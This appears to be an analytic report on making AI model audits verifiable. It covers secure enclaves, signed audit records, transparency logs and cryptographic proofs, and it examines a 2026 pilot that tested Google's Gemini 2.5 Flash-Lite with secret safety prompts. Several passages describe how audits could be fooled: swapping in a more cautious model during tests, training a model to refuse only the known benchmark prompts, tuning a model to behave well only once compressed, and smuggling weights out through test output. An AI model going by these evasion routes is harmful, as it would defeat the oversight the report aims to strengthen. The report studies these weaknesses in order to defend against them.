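According to Beers and Toner, the enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The certificates were useful to Anthropic and the institute because they knew what they had approved. Outsiders had no published score to check, and a certificate for the test code would not by itself have shown which model had answered the questions. Beers and Toner mention protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one only as a feature OpenMined might add later.

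## Can outsiders check that a published score belongs to a particular model?

The 2024 test gave outsiders no way to connect a score to a model. In June 2025, Schnabl, Hugenroth and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed one in *Attestable Audits*. In their design, an enclave runs a test, signs a record of the model and test it loaded, and publishes this record with the score. Another enclave can later run the same model for users and sign each answer, so users can tell whether they are using the model that received the score.

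### From the model file to the user's answer

The design has three protocols: preparation, audit and inference. Each starts with a fresh enclave that loads a public disk image, and participants check the enclave's attestation before sending any secrets.

The preparation step compresses the model to fit into a small enclave, using quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The model owner uploads the encrypted original $M$. The enclave decrypts it, produces the compressed version $M_q$, and returns that to the owner encrypted. It also signs the hashes $H(M)$ and $H(M_q)$ together. The signed hashes show, without revealing either file, that an approved program produced $M_q$ from $M$.

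For the audit, the model owner uploads $M_q$, and the evaluator uploads the test code and questions, which it has agreed with a regulator beforehand. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops code inside it from interfering with the rest of the enclave, so neither side's files can tamper with the hashes. The enclave releases only one aggregate result, $R$, publishes it with a signed record, and shuts down.

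At the inference stage, an enclave downloads the earlier records and includes them in its attestation. The model owner loads a model, and the enclave stops if the model's hash does not match the records. A user sends an encrypted prompt $p$ and receives the answer $x$ with a signature over $H(M)$, $p$, $x$ and $R$. Each session gets a new enclave with empty memory. If the answer is harmful, the user can show the signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

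Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit enclave signs the score together with the hashes, but in their pseudocode it signs only the model hash $H(M_q)$ and the hash of the test, and publishes the score $R$ separately. Anyone relaying the two could change a score of 51% to 91% without invalidating the signature. The inference enclave would then sign the false score, because it takes $R$ from the published records. This is probably a slip, since another line of the pseudocode encrypts the compressed model with a value that anyone on the network could have copied. Adding $R$ to the signed data would fix it.

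Even with this repair, outsiders learn only that a certain model got a certain score on a test with a certain hash. Because the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the evaluator and the regulator about the quality of the test. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, adapts the design to funding agencies that score applications with a language model, and acknowledges the same limit. An applicant could check that the agency used the declared model and marking scheme on the unaltered application, but human reviewers and separate audits would have to judge whether the mark was fair.

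### What a public log adds

The enclaves publish their records in a transparency log, a public list that its operator can add to but cannot edit without detection. Such logs usually use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes every entry, then combines and hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the list, the operator supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from it, about 20 for a list of a million entries. Browser makers already rely on such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates.

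The records are signed, so they would be hard to forge even without a log. But without one, a model owner could show one score to a regulator and an older, better one to customers, or later withdraw a bad result. A log makes this difficult, provided somebody compares the roots that different people see, because a dishonest operator could keep two lists.

The log contains only the results that reach it. Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers may intercept and alter messages, but they exclude attackers who block them. An owner who controls the network could therefore repeat the audit ten times and let only the best result through. Outsiders would see only that result, although the evaluator would know about the other runs because it has to upload the test for each one.

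### Three benchmarks in a small enclave

Schnabl and colleagues ran the audit in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. XSum tests short summaries, which a program scores on a scale up to 1 by comparing them with reference summaries. ToxicChat contains messages from real users, some meant to provoke toxic answers, and another program counts how often the model gives one.

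For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary Amazon machines, once with the same number of processor cores as the enclave and once at the same hourly price. They also ran the uncompressed model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | \$0.38 | \$0.19 | \$0.38 | \$0.89 |
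| Price per 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$2.61 | \$3.01 | \$0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat, toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Per token (a word or part of a word), the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary machine with the same number of cores. The enclave was only about 10% slower, but it needed a machine twice as expensive because the host reserves some of the cores. Most of the extra cost therefore has nothing to do with encryption.

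The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU and was 110 times slower. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this is the ratio between the ordinary 4-core machine and the GPU (\$2.61 to \$0.12).

These ratios matter less for a short test than for the inference protocol. Half of the XSum summaries were no longer than 38 tokens, so 500 of them come to roughly 19,000 tokens. At the measured speed, the GPU would write them in a minute and a half, while the enclave would take nearly three hours and cost about a dollar. An evaluator could easily accept that for a one-time audit. Under the inference protocol, however, the model owner would have to serve every customer from an enclave, and a customer would wait almost two minutes for a 200-token answer.

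Schnabl and colleagues attribute the cost to the processors, which are slow for AI, and expect GPU enclaves to be far cheaper. They also had to trust Amazon, which designed the enclave and rented out the machine. They suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can pick the attestation they trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but it gives thieves more opportunities, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model's weights or the test questions.

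### Does the compressed model's score count for the original?

Schnabl and colleagues want to use the preparation record to convince others that an audit of $M_q$ is a valid approximation to an audit of $M$. The record isn't enough on its own, because it shows only where the compressed file came from, and the similarity of the two models' behavior has to be measured.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, while the original scored 58.9% on the GPU. That is a large difference for a benchmark that developers use to rank models. Chance explains some of it, since the three runs of the same compressed model ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%.

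Another part of the gap may come from how the table counts unreadable answers. In the enclave, about one answer in ten was not a readable A, B, C or D. Excluding these raises the compressed model's score to 57.4%. For the GPU, the paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% in a sentence that does not explain the difference. If 54.6% is the GPU's score with unreadable answers counted as wrong, the table compares the enclave's stricter score with the GPU's more lenient one. The gap would then be 3.2 points with unreadable answers counted as wrong for both, and 1.5 points with them excluded for both.

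A separate experiment outside the enclave supports this. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 2, 4 and 8 bits and kept everything else the same. Among readable answers, the 4-bit model got 56.2% right on MMLU and the 8-bit model 57.5%. On XSum they scored 0.488 and 0.49. So the larger XSum gap in the table, 0.47 against 0.58, probably has a cause other than compression. The GPU run also used different software and a different limit on text length. Nobody ran the 16-bit model under the same conditions as the compressed ones, so the loss from compression alone is unknown.

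Average accuracy is the wrong comparison for a safety test. A regulator would want to know whether the original model refuses the same dangerous requests as the compressed version. The toxicity results don't establish this, although the counts were close, with 12 toxic answers out of 500 in the enclave and 13 on the GPU. A count of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.2%, and even with equal rates, the two versions could fail on different prompts. Compression also changes nearly all the weights slightly, so a dishonest owner could look for a model that behaves badly before compression and well after it, then have the compressed version audited.

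An audit of the compressed model therefore seems good enough to roughly indicate the original's general ability, but it seems to be weak evidence of the original's safety. The owner can avoid this problem by selling the compressed model itself, so customers get exactly what the evaluator tested. Otherwise, the audit would need a larger enclave.

### The same model without compression

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) tested the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave that combined Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The model takes up 15 GB and the GPU has 94 GB, so there was no longer a reason to compress this particular model.

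PAL\*M produces signed statements about operations on a model, such as training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and answering a prompt. Whoever requests an operation sends a random challenge with the request. The enclave hashes the inputs as it loads them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. Intel's hardware then signs the operation's name, the challenge, all the hashes and a measurement of the enclave's software. The evidence also includes an attestation from the GPU. For an evaluation, the hashes cover the model, the tokeniser that splits text into tokens, the test questions and the score. The signed data includes the item missing from the Cambridge pseudocode.

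Every statement identifies its inputs and outputs by hash, so people can link statements that share a hash. A fine-tuning statement shows which data went into a model, as AICert's record did, and an evaluation statement with the same model hash shows how that model scored.

Hashing large datasets was the difficult part. AI software often leaves a dataset on the disk and reads records in random order as it needs them. Hashing the whole file at the start doesn't help, because the disk is outside the enclave and the machine's operator could swap a record between the hashing and the reading. Hashing each record as it arrives solves this, but an ordinary running hash depends on the reading order, so nobody could know in advance which value to expect.

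Chantasantitam and colleagues use a hash for unordered collections. If $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, the enclave computes

$$\prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q,$$

where $h$ turns each record, joined to its position, into a number and $q$ is a prime of 2,048 bits. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so every honest reading of the full dataset leads to the same value. The position numbers stop the operator from returning record 7 when the enclave asks for record 3, since $h(d_7 \,\|\, 3)$ would change the product.

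This takes about 2.3 milliseconds per record in the evaluations, which is a noticeable share of the run time when the model answers each question quickly. Llama took 7.7 to 7.8 minutes on MMLU in the enclave without PAL\*M. With PAL\*M, it took 7.9 minutes when the questions fitted into protected memory and 8.8 minutes when they stayed on the disk. A translation test with only 3,003 records and much longer answers took about two hours, and PAL\*M added at most 0.5% to that time.

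The abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the tables show slightly more for Llama, at 11.2% for MMLU from disk and 11.4% for a conversation of 50 prompts. These percentages are shares of the total time, including the overhead. Relative to the time without PAL\*M, which is how most readers would understand "overhead", both figures are about 13%. The difference is much larger for a single prompt, where the paper lists 66% but the time tripled, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. None of these figures include the overhead of the enclave itself, because the baseline runs already used one.

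PAL\*M is also less suitable than the Cambridge design for a secret test. In the workflow Chantasantitam and colleagues describe, ordinary software on the model owner's machine receives the request and saves its contents to disk before the enclave reads them. The hashes would expose any tampering, but they do not stop the owner from reading the questions. An evaluator would have to encrypt the questions for the enclave, as in the Cambridge audit. The researchers checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on an abstract model of a protocol. They did not consider physical attacks on the hardware.

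### Linking each answer to the audited model

Nearly all of the extra time for a single prompt went into hashing the 15 GB of weights. Hashing took 27 seconds for that prompt and 28 seconds for the 50-prompt conversation. A service that keeps the model in protected memory can therefore hash the weights once and reuse the result. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this when the enclave starts, and *KNOX* (2026), a design for AI agents on the same kind of Intel and NVIDIA hardware, does it once per run. After that, each answer requires only a hash of the short texts and a signature.

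The hash changes whenever the weights do, so if the owner retrains the model to correct a small fault, the old audit no longer applies, however little the behaviour has changed. The hash also covers only the weights, but a score depends on other things too, such as the prompts. The model that Schnabl and colleagues ran on their GPU scored 58.9% on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompts, and they note that Meta reports 66.7% for the same model, using prompts with five. An owner can also alter a model's behaviour with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* therefore ties the system prompt to each answer as well. A regulator would need to ask for this. Otherwise, an owner could have a model tested with cautious instructions and sell it with permissive ones.

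Researchers discussed this question in May 2026 at a workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention because it looked feasible and developers have their own reasons to want it. It would help them notice if an employee or an intruder had tampered with a model in use. Anthropic had already promised to develop a prototype.

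### Cryptography instead of a trusted chip

Everything so far depends on the chip manufacturers. Cryptographers have two ways around them, and both are expensive.

Secure multi-party computation, which descends from Yao's protocol for the two millionaires, is one alternative to an enclave. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, 2024) compares the two. It describes a platform meant to keep benchmarks out of training data. The model owner and the benchmark owner choose whether to trust one of themselves, a third party, an enclave or cryptography alone, and the platform publishes the results on a leaderboard. The cryptographic option uses EzPC, a system in which the two owners' machines exchange encrypted messages throughout the computation and neither learns anything beyond the result.

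The tests ran on H100 GPUs. Llama-2-7B, a predecessor of the Cambridge model, took 0.0530 seconds per sample without protection, 0.0535 seconds in the enclave, and 12.3 seconds with EzPC. The full benchmark of 5,153 samples would take under five minutes in the enclave and more than 17 hours with EzPC. EzPC's two machines would also have to exchange about 199,000 GB of data, or 39 GB per sample. Across the four models in the comparison, the enclave added between 1% and 18% to the running time, while EzPC was between 230 and 1,460 times slower than the unprotected run. The timings are averages over only ten samples, with 100 tokens each for the language models, so the small percentages are rough, but the difference between the enclave and EzPC is too large for that to matter.

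EzPC also requires the benchmark owner to know the model's architecture. Its guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol, so it doesn't cover a model owner who cheats, which is what an outsider reading a leaderboard worries about. Stricter protocols exist, but they need even more computing resources.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The model owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights produced it from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

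Checking a computation is much quicker than repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, is an example. Suppose someone claims that $AB = C$ for three $n \times n$ matrices. Recomputing $AB$ in the usual way takes $n^3$ multiplications, but a checker can choose a random vector $r$ and compare $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes only $3n^2$. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ and $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides agree with a probability of at most $1/p$. For a prime near two billion, a false claim therefore has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Full proof systems extend such random checks to every step of the model and use commitments so that the checker does not need the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems add random masking to hide the weights.

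Producing the proof is the slow part, though it has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which works for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal service needs to read the same text.

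*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system whose proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. A proof for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents, or about \$1.56 per 100,000 tokens. That is less than the Cambridge team paid in 2025 to run a model a quarter of the size in its enclave, although the two prices may be based on different ways of counting tokens. Proofs are still very expensive compared with a GPU enclave. Unlike FlashProve, Sable also doesn't hide the weights completely, and someone who collected around 20,000 proofs could reconstruct them.

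FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. This may be enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. Solberg reports that FlashProve processes 1,024-token passages at 111 tokens per second on one H100. At that rate, proving 500 MMLU questions would take about an hour and a quarter, and the proofs would fill 9.4 GB.

These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, but AI services normally use rounded decimals, so FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a whole-number copy of the model. As with the compressed model, the proven score belongs to a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless the owner serves them with the copy too. FlashProve's copy picks a different next token from the 16-bit model in 6.8% of cases on one set of text and 9.4% on another. Sable's copies of two Qwen3 models score up to 1.6 points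 lower than the originals on MMLU. Song proposes proving random samples of the original computation instead, but with the default settings an owner could falsify just under half of the work and still pass.

A proof also doesn't keep the test secret, because the model owner has to run the model on the questions to prove the answers and can therefore read them. Zero-knowledge proofs could show which model earned a score on a public benchmark, but an evaluator with a private benchmark would still need an enclave or EzPC, which is very slow.

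## How was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tested in 2026?

In 2026, two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, with secret prompts inside an enclave. The design was meant to stop Google from reading the prompts and the evaluators from copying the model. The 2024 test and the academic prototypes had used models that anyone can download, so a failure of the protection would not have harmed the model's owner. In the 2026 test, a failure could have harmed both Google and the evaluators.

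Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026 and referred readers to a technical report. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest and cheapest model in a family Google released in 2025.

### The participants

Google DeepMind supplied the model, and OpenMined supplied its PySyft software. The prompts came from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities that develops benchmarks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test and judged the answers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as an American nonprofit think tank that is trying to make outside audits of the leading AI developers effective and universal.

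Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test after AVERI's, using its own prompts. Trask and colleagues say only that the prompts were private and designed to elicit harmful content "in Singapore's context". They do not give the topics or languages, or say who judged the answers. The test let a national institute question a foreign company's model without revealing the prompts to the company. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly useful for government bodies and for tests of cybersecurity skills.

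The enclave hid the prompts from Google but not from the evaluators. This didn't matter to the Singapore institute, which owned its prompts. But AVERI used prompts owned by MLCommons, which had to rely on AVERI not to leak them.

The five organisations that took part in the test also wrote the technical report, and half of its thirty authors are from Google. Trask lists affiliations with both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders, although it credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting the work from the first prototypes to the Gemini test.

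### Prompts that no model had processed

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate and risky specialist advice on subjects such as health or law. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers in an ordinary run send the prompts to a model and record its answers. Other models, trained for the purpose, then flag the answers that break the benchmark's rules.

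Contamination would affect this kind of benchmark differently from a mathematics test, because the safe response to a dangerous request is often a refusal. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact prompts in the benchmark, which would raise its score even though the model might still comply with reworded versions of the same requests.

Keeping the prompts private helps, but ordinary testing gradually exposes them, because each company that hosts a tested model receives them. The pilot used prompts from MLCommons's reserve set, which no model had processed before. The suppliers who wrote these prompts had to follow strict non-disclosure rules. MLCommons's working groups, which included AVERI representatives, defined the hazards and the criteria for judging answers, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within these groups.

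The selected prompts dealt with cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Trask and colleagues cite version 1.0 of the benchmark when introducing the prompts and version 1.4 when describing the criteria. AVERI may have judged older prompts by newer criteria, or one of the version numbers may be a mistake. Anyone comparing the results with other AILuminate results would need to know which version's criteria were used, because the same answer could pass under one version and fail under another.

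Testers could also have used the reserve prompts to look for contamination. Suppose Gemini gave unsafe answers to 2% of the AILuminate prompts that Google might already have received, and to 6% of equally difficult reserve prompts. That difference would suggest that Google had trained the model on the older prompts, deliberately or not. Trask and colleagues report no such comparison. If the enclave worked, no model's owner has seen the reserve prompts, so MLCommons could still use them to make this comparison later.

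### From AVERI's computer to Gemini and back

The test ran on a virtual machine in Google Cloud's Confidential Space. Intel TDX encrypted the virtual machine's memory, and the model ran on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. In an earlier announcement, Google Cloud listed the secure sharing of proprietary models among the uses of Confidential Space, which is roughly how the pilot used it.

Trask and colleagues describe a general procedure for such tests and then, more briefly, the pilot. Together, the two descriptions cover most of what happens to a single prompt.

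Before uploading anything, AVERI and Google each use PySyft to request the enclave's attestation and compare the measurements with the values they expect. Each then uploads its code and its secret asset. Each party needs only a Python session, from which it sends everything straight to the enclave, whereas in the 2024 test Anthropic and the UK institute each had to set up a cluster of machines to hold their assets.

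Trask and colleagues suggest Google Colab as one place to run this session. That would be a poor choice for AVERI because Colab normally runs on Google's servers, so prompts would be in plain text on Google's computers before they reached the enclave. The encryption protects a prompt only once AVERI applies it, so AVERI would have to encrypt its prompts on a machine outside Google's control. The report does not say what AVERI used.

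The mock assets used in the 2024 test are now optional. If a model only takes and returns text, its owner can tell the evaluator which standard interface it uses, and the evaluator can write its code for that interface. As in 2024, both sides must approve the code before anything runs, though AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of Google's code.

Google's weights enter the enclave over an encrypted connection when the system starts. They are uncompressed, so the pilot avoids the problem with the Cambridge experiment, which tested only a compressed copy of the model. A Google program called Model Server loads the weights and waits for prompts.

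AVERI encrypts the prompt and sends it to the enclave, where the software decrypts it and passes it to Model Server through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The readable prompt therefore does not have to travel over a network. Gemini generates an answer, which leaves the enclave encrypted. AVERI decrypts the answer, and an AVERI staff member reads it and decides whether it breaks the benchmark's rules. At the end of the test, the participants shut the enclave down.

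Whoever launches the enclave pays for it and can switch it off at any time. Trask and colleagues do not say who launched it in the pilot. A model owner who launched the enclave could stop a test, but would find it hard to avoid a bad result this way because the owner can't see how the test is going.

### Whole answers or only a score?

AVERI's staff probably judged the decrypted answers themselves, as the text of the technical report describes. A diagram in the report instead shows the enclave sending the evaluator "aggregate metrics", such as the percentage of unsafe answers, but the diagram illustrates the general method, while the text describes this particular test. OpenMined's announcement also supports the text's account, since it lists the responses as well as the prompts among the things Google could not see.

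Releasing only a score would require automatic grading inside the enclave. AILuminate's usual evaluator models could do this, but MLCommons lists their mistakes among the benchmark's main sources of uncertainty, along with the choice of prompts and the variation in a model's answers between attempts. AVERI's staff were able to reread doubtful answers and notice harmful features that the criteria didn't anticipate, which nobody could do if the enclave released only a percentage.

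In return, Google accepted the risk that AVERI's code could copy part of the model's weights into the file of answers. The file leaves the enclave encrypted for AVERI, so Google cannot check its contents and would have had to spot any such copying in the code beforehand. The answers reveal little that is secret, since ordinary customers already see Gemini's answers. An enclave that releases only a single percentage leaves far less room for stolen weights. Limiting the size of the output would also help, since a thousand answers of a few hundred words each take up only a few megabytes, while the weights of a model like this take up gigabytes.

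Human grading also limits what outsiders can verify. The enclave can sign a record showing that a certain model produced certain answers, but it can't prove that people graded those answers properly. A published score from this pilot would therefore have depended on AVERI's honesty and care. In the Cambridge design, the enclave itself calculates the score.

### What the participants left out

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilot's "methodology and findings". The report covers the methodology but contains no findings about Gemini's answers. It gives no scores for either test and doesn't indicate, even roughly, how often the model gave an unsafe answer.

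It does not give the number of prompts either, and without that a score would mean little. Suppose AVERI's staff read $n$ answers and found none of them unsafe. The highest rate of unsafe answers $p$ still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 100 answers, $p$ is about 3%. If those were divided equally among the five hazard areas, each area would have 20 answers and a limit of about 14%. With 1,000 answers in each area, the limit would be 0.3%. A perfect result could therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on the number of answers. People read the answers, so there were probably not tens of thousands of them, but the report gives no basis for a closer estimate.

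Readers would also need to know how AVERI judged the answers, but the report does not say how many people took part, whether two of them read each answer independently, or how often they disagreed. An answer that declines to give instructions and then explains the general principle is much harder to classify than a plain refusal.

Trask and colleagues also give no running time or cost, and they did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model down. Timings would have been especially useful for comparison with the 2024 test, where the reported 28 minutes covered the approval of code that could leak only public files. They could have shown how much longer lawyers, security staff and engineers need when the files are valuable, and whether the second evaluator got through the process faster than the first.

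There may be good reasons for some of these gaps. Describing failures in detail could reveal the prompts that caused them, and an agreement with Google may have limited what the evaluators could publish. But neither reason seems to apply to the number of prompts or the running time, and a percentage for each hazard area would not have revealed any individual prompt.

### A test of the procedure

The technical report therefore provides evidence about a way of testing models, but almost none about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. Even a published AILuminate grade would have been only modest evidence of safety. According to MLCommons, a good grade means that a system seems to present no more risk than a reference group of available models, within the hazards tested, not that it is free of risk. AVERI's results would not have been directly comparable with these grades, because people judged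 the answers instead of the usual evaluator models.

The report also does not specify which version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in the enclave, though Google has released more than one. It does not say whether the model had the system prompt and safety filters that accompany it in Google's products. A filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model could change the results considerably. The report also gives no hash of the weights that someone could later compare with a model in use.

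An evaluation enclave makes it easier for a developer to cheat, because every prompt sent to it belongs to a test. The developer could load a more cautious version of the model without needing to see any prompts. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and it had little reason to, since nobody was going to publish a score. The risk would matter much more if a sale or a licence depended on the result.

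The pilot is much stronger evidence about the procedure than the 2024 test. Trask and colleagues write that the method depends on whether organisations are confident enough to entrust it with their own assets, and several did so in the pilot. OpenMined reports that security, legal and engineering staff at Google worked on the project. MLCommons let AVERI use prompts that would have lost much of their value if leaked. The software also ran a commercial model, which is harder than running GPT-2.

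Google's decision is slightly less impressive because the weights never left its own cloud and the model was far from its most valuable. If Flash-Lite had leaked, competitors would have learned something about how Google builds small models, but they would not have obtained its best model. The evaluators arguably took the greater risk, because they wanted to hide their prompts from Google but sent them to a machine in Google's cloud.

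### Was this the first test of its kind?

In the headline of its announcement, Google calls the tests "the world's first double-blind AI evaluations", but in the text it limits the claim to a proprietary, "frontier class" model. Trask and colleagues are more cautious still in the technical report, writing that they believe this was the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class proprietary weights and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

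The 2024 test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute had the same basic arrangement, but Trask and colleagues reported at the time that it used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. So although the 2024 test was the earlier demonstration of the software, the Gemini pilot was the first of the two to protect real secrets.

MedPerf, an open-source platform that MLCommons launched in 2023 to test medical AI on data from many hospitals, is a more serious rival. Its original method sends the model to each hospital and leaves the patient data there. Dana-Farber, an American cancer institute that helped test the platform, reports that researchers used it at 32 sites on six continents to compare 41 models that outline brain tumours in scans. Keeping the data in place protects patients, but a hospital that runs the model on its own computers could copy the model.

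An enclave can remove that weakness. MLCommons built an early prototype in which a hospital deposits its dataset in an enclave with a digital contract that sets out what others may do with the data. The system enforces these rules whenever someone asks to test a model.

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks before the Gemini announcement, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf now ran in Google's Confidential Space, using the same combination of Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs as the Gemini pilot. According to Mitchell, neither the participating institutions nor Google could see the patient data or the model's code during a test. Researchers were already using the system to check tumour models against private brain scans from several countries.

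Alexandros Karargyris, who leads MedPerf, also co-wrote the Gemini report, which cites the medical work.

A MedPerf result shows why private test data are useful. One model was 95% accurate at one institution but only 63% at another. Mitchell does not make clear whether the tests ran inside the enclave. Still, a doctor can learn something about the model from these figures, and the Gemini report contains nothing comparable.

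So by August 2026 others had already used an enclave to hide a model from the owner of the test data and the data from the owner of the model. The data were secret, since hospitals cannot publish their patients' scans, but it is less certain that the models were. Mitchell mentions developers who are reluctant to hand over proprietary code, but the only users he names are academic researchers, and he does not identify a commercial model. The Gemini pilot may well have been the first such test of a large developer's proprietary language model, but Google's headline claims too much because it does not limit the claim to such models.

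"Frontier-class" is also generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)* dates the later version of the model to 25 September 2025, eleven months before the announcement. Epoch AI lists that version at 30% on VPCT, a test of reasoning about physical events in pictures, compared with 66% for an OpenAI model released the month before and 91% for the best model on record. Google does not publish the model's size, but the hardware gives a hint. If all the weights were in the GPU's 80 GB of memory at 16 bits each, the model would have fewer than 40 billion parameters. "Proprietary" describes the achievement better than "frontier-class", because outsiders could download the models in earlier tests but not this one.

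### What "double-blind" means here

"Mutual secrecy", a term Trask and colleagues also use, describes the Gemini pilot more accurately than "double-blind". In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, which keeps their expectations from influencing the results. In the pilot, AVERI knew it was testing a Google model and Google knew AVERI was testing it, but neither could see the other's secret asset.

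Isaac and colleagues compare the pilot to an exam in which the student must not see the questions in advance. If their comparison is extended to marking, the pilot hid the questions from the student but let the examiner see the student's name. Universities often remove names from exam papers because a marker's opinion of a student can affect the mark.

The same could happen with AVERI's grading, because people judged the answers. A judge who hopes that Google will take part in more tests might grade a borderline answer too leniently, while one who expects large companies to cut corners might be too strict. An automatic grader wouldn't have these particular motives.

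AVERI could have made the grading blind fairly easily. It could have run the same prompts through a few open models on its own computers, which would not have exposed the prompts to any company. Its staff could then have judged all the answers in random order, with the models' names removed. Some judges might still have recognised Gemini by its style, but they would at least have had other models to compare its score with.

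## Whom do the model owner and the evaluator still have to trust?

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to trust Google much more than Google had to trust AVERI. Google supplied code that AVERI could not read and ran the cloud that hosted the test. AVERI also relied on Google's services to verify the enclave that was supposed to keep Google out. The pilot therefore protected the prompts fairly well against accidental exposure, but much less well against a model owner determined to read them.

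### Secret code

Both sides have to approve everything that runs in the enclave, but inference code is a trade secret because it reveals the model's architecture and how its owner makes it run fast. An evaluator may also want to hide a clever way of scoring answers.

Trask and colleagues propose blacking out passages of the code. Programs are built from functions that call smaller functions, and the most basic ones contain no secrets. One example is the function that adds two grids of numbers in PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models. The secret is which functions the code calls and in what order. A program called syft-restrict therefore checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, which includes functions that do calculations and excludes any that can send data out of the enclave.

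Suppose Google blacked out fifty lines of code, one of which copied every prompt to a Google server. That line would have to call a function that opens a network connection. The function isn't on the list, so the check would fail and AVERI wouldn't send its prompts. If the check passed, AVERI still wouldn't know what the fifty lines calculate, but it would know that they can't send the prompts anywhere.

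The check protects the prompts but doesn't guarantee that the answers are the model's own. A model owner could recognise dangerous requests and replace the model's answers with refusals, using only permitted arithmetic.

It also seems less suitable for the evaluator's hidden code, because that code's output is supposed to leave the enclave. The code could disguise weights as test scores with a few additions and multiplications. Trask and colleagues would exclude functions that leak the owner's secrets, but it is hard to see how any list of functions could do this if the hidden code can read the weights. Giving the code only the model's answers would be safer.

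In the pilot, Google could not apply the method to all of its code. The check is useful only if outsiders can read the listed functions, because a function with a harmless name could do anything. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses some of Google's proprietary functions, and the participants decided that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect some of the code or restrict what it did, and it accepted the setup knowing this. Trask and colleagues do not say how much code was involved. It could have been a few fast mathematical routines or most of the software that served the model.

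Two measures could reduce this risk without publishing the code. The attestation covered Google's software, so a reviewer whom both sides trust could read the code under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that its hash matches the attested one. Alternatively, an open-source program could enclose the secret code and block every connection except the one that delivers the answers. The sandbox in the Cambridge design could do this. Trask and colleagues report that Google's Model Server exchanged prompts and answers through a local channel, but they don't report whether anything stopped it from opening others.

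### When one company has several roles

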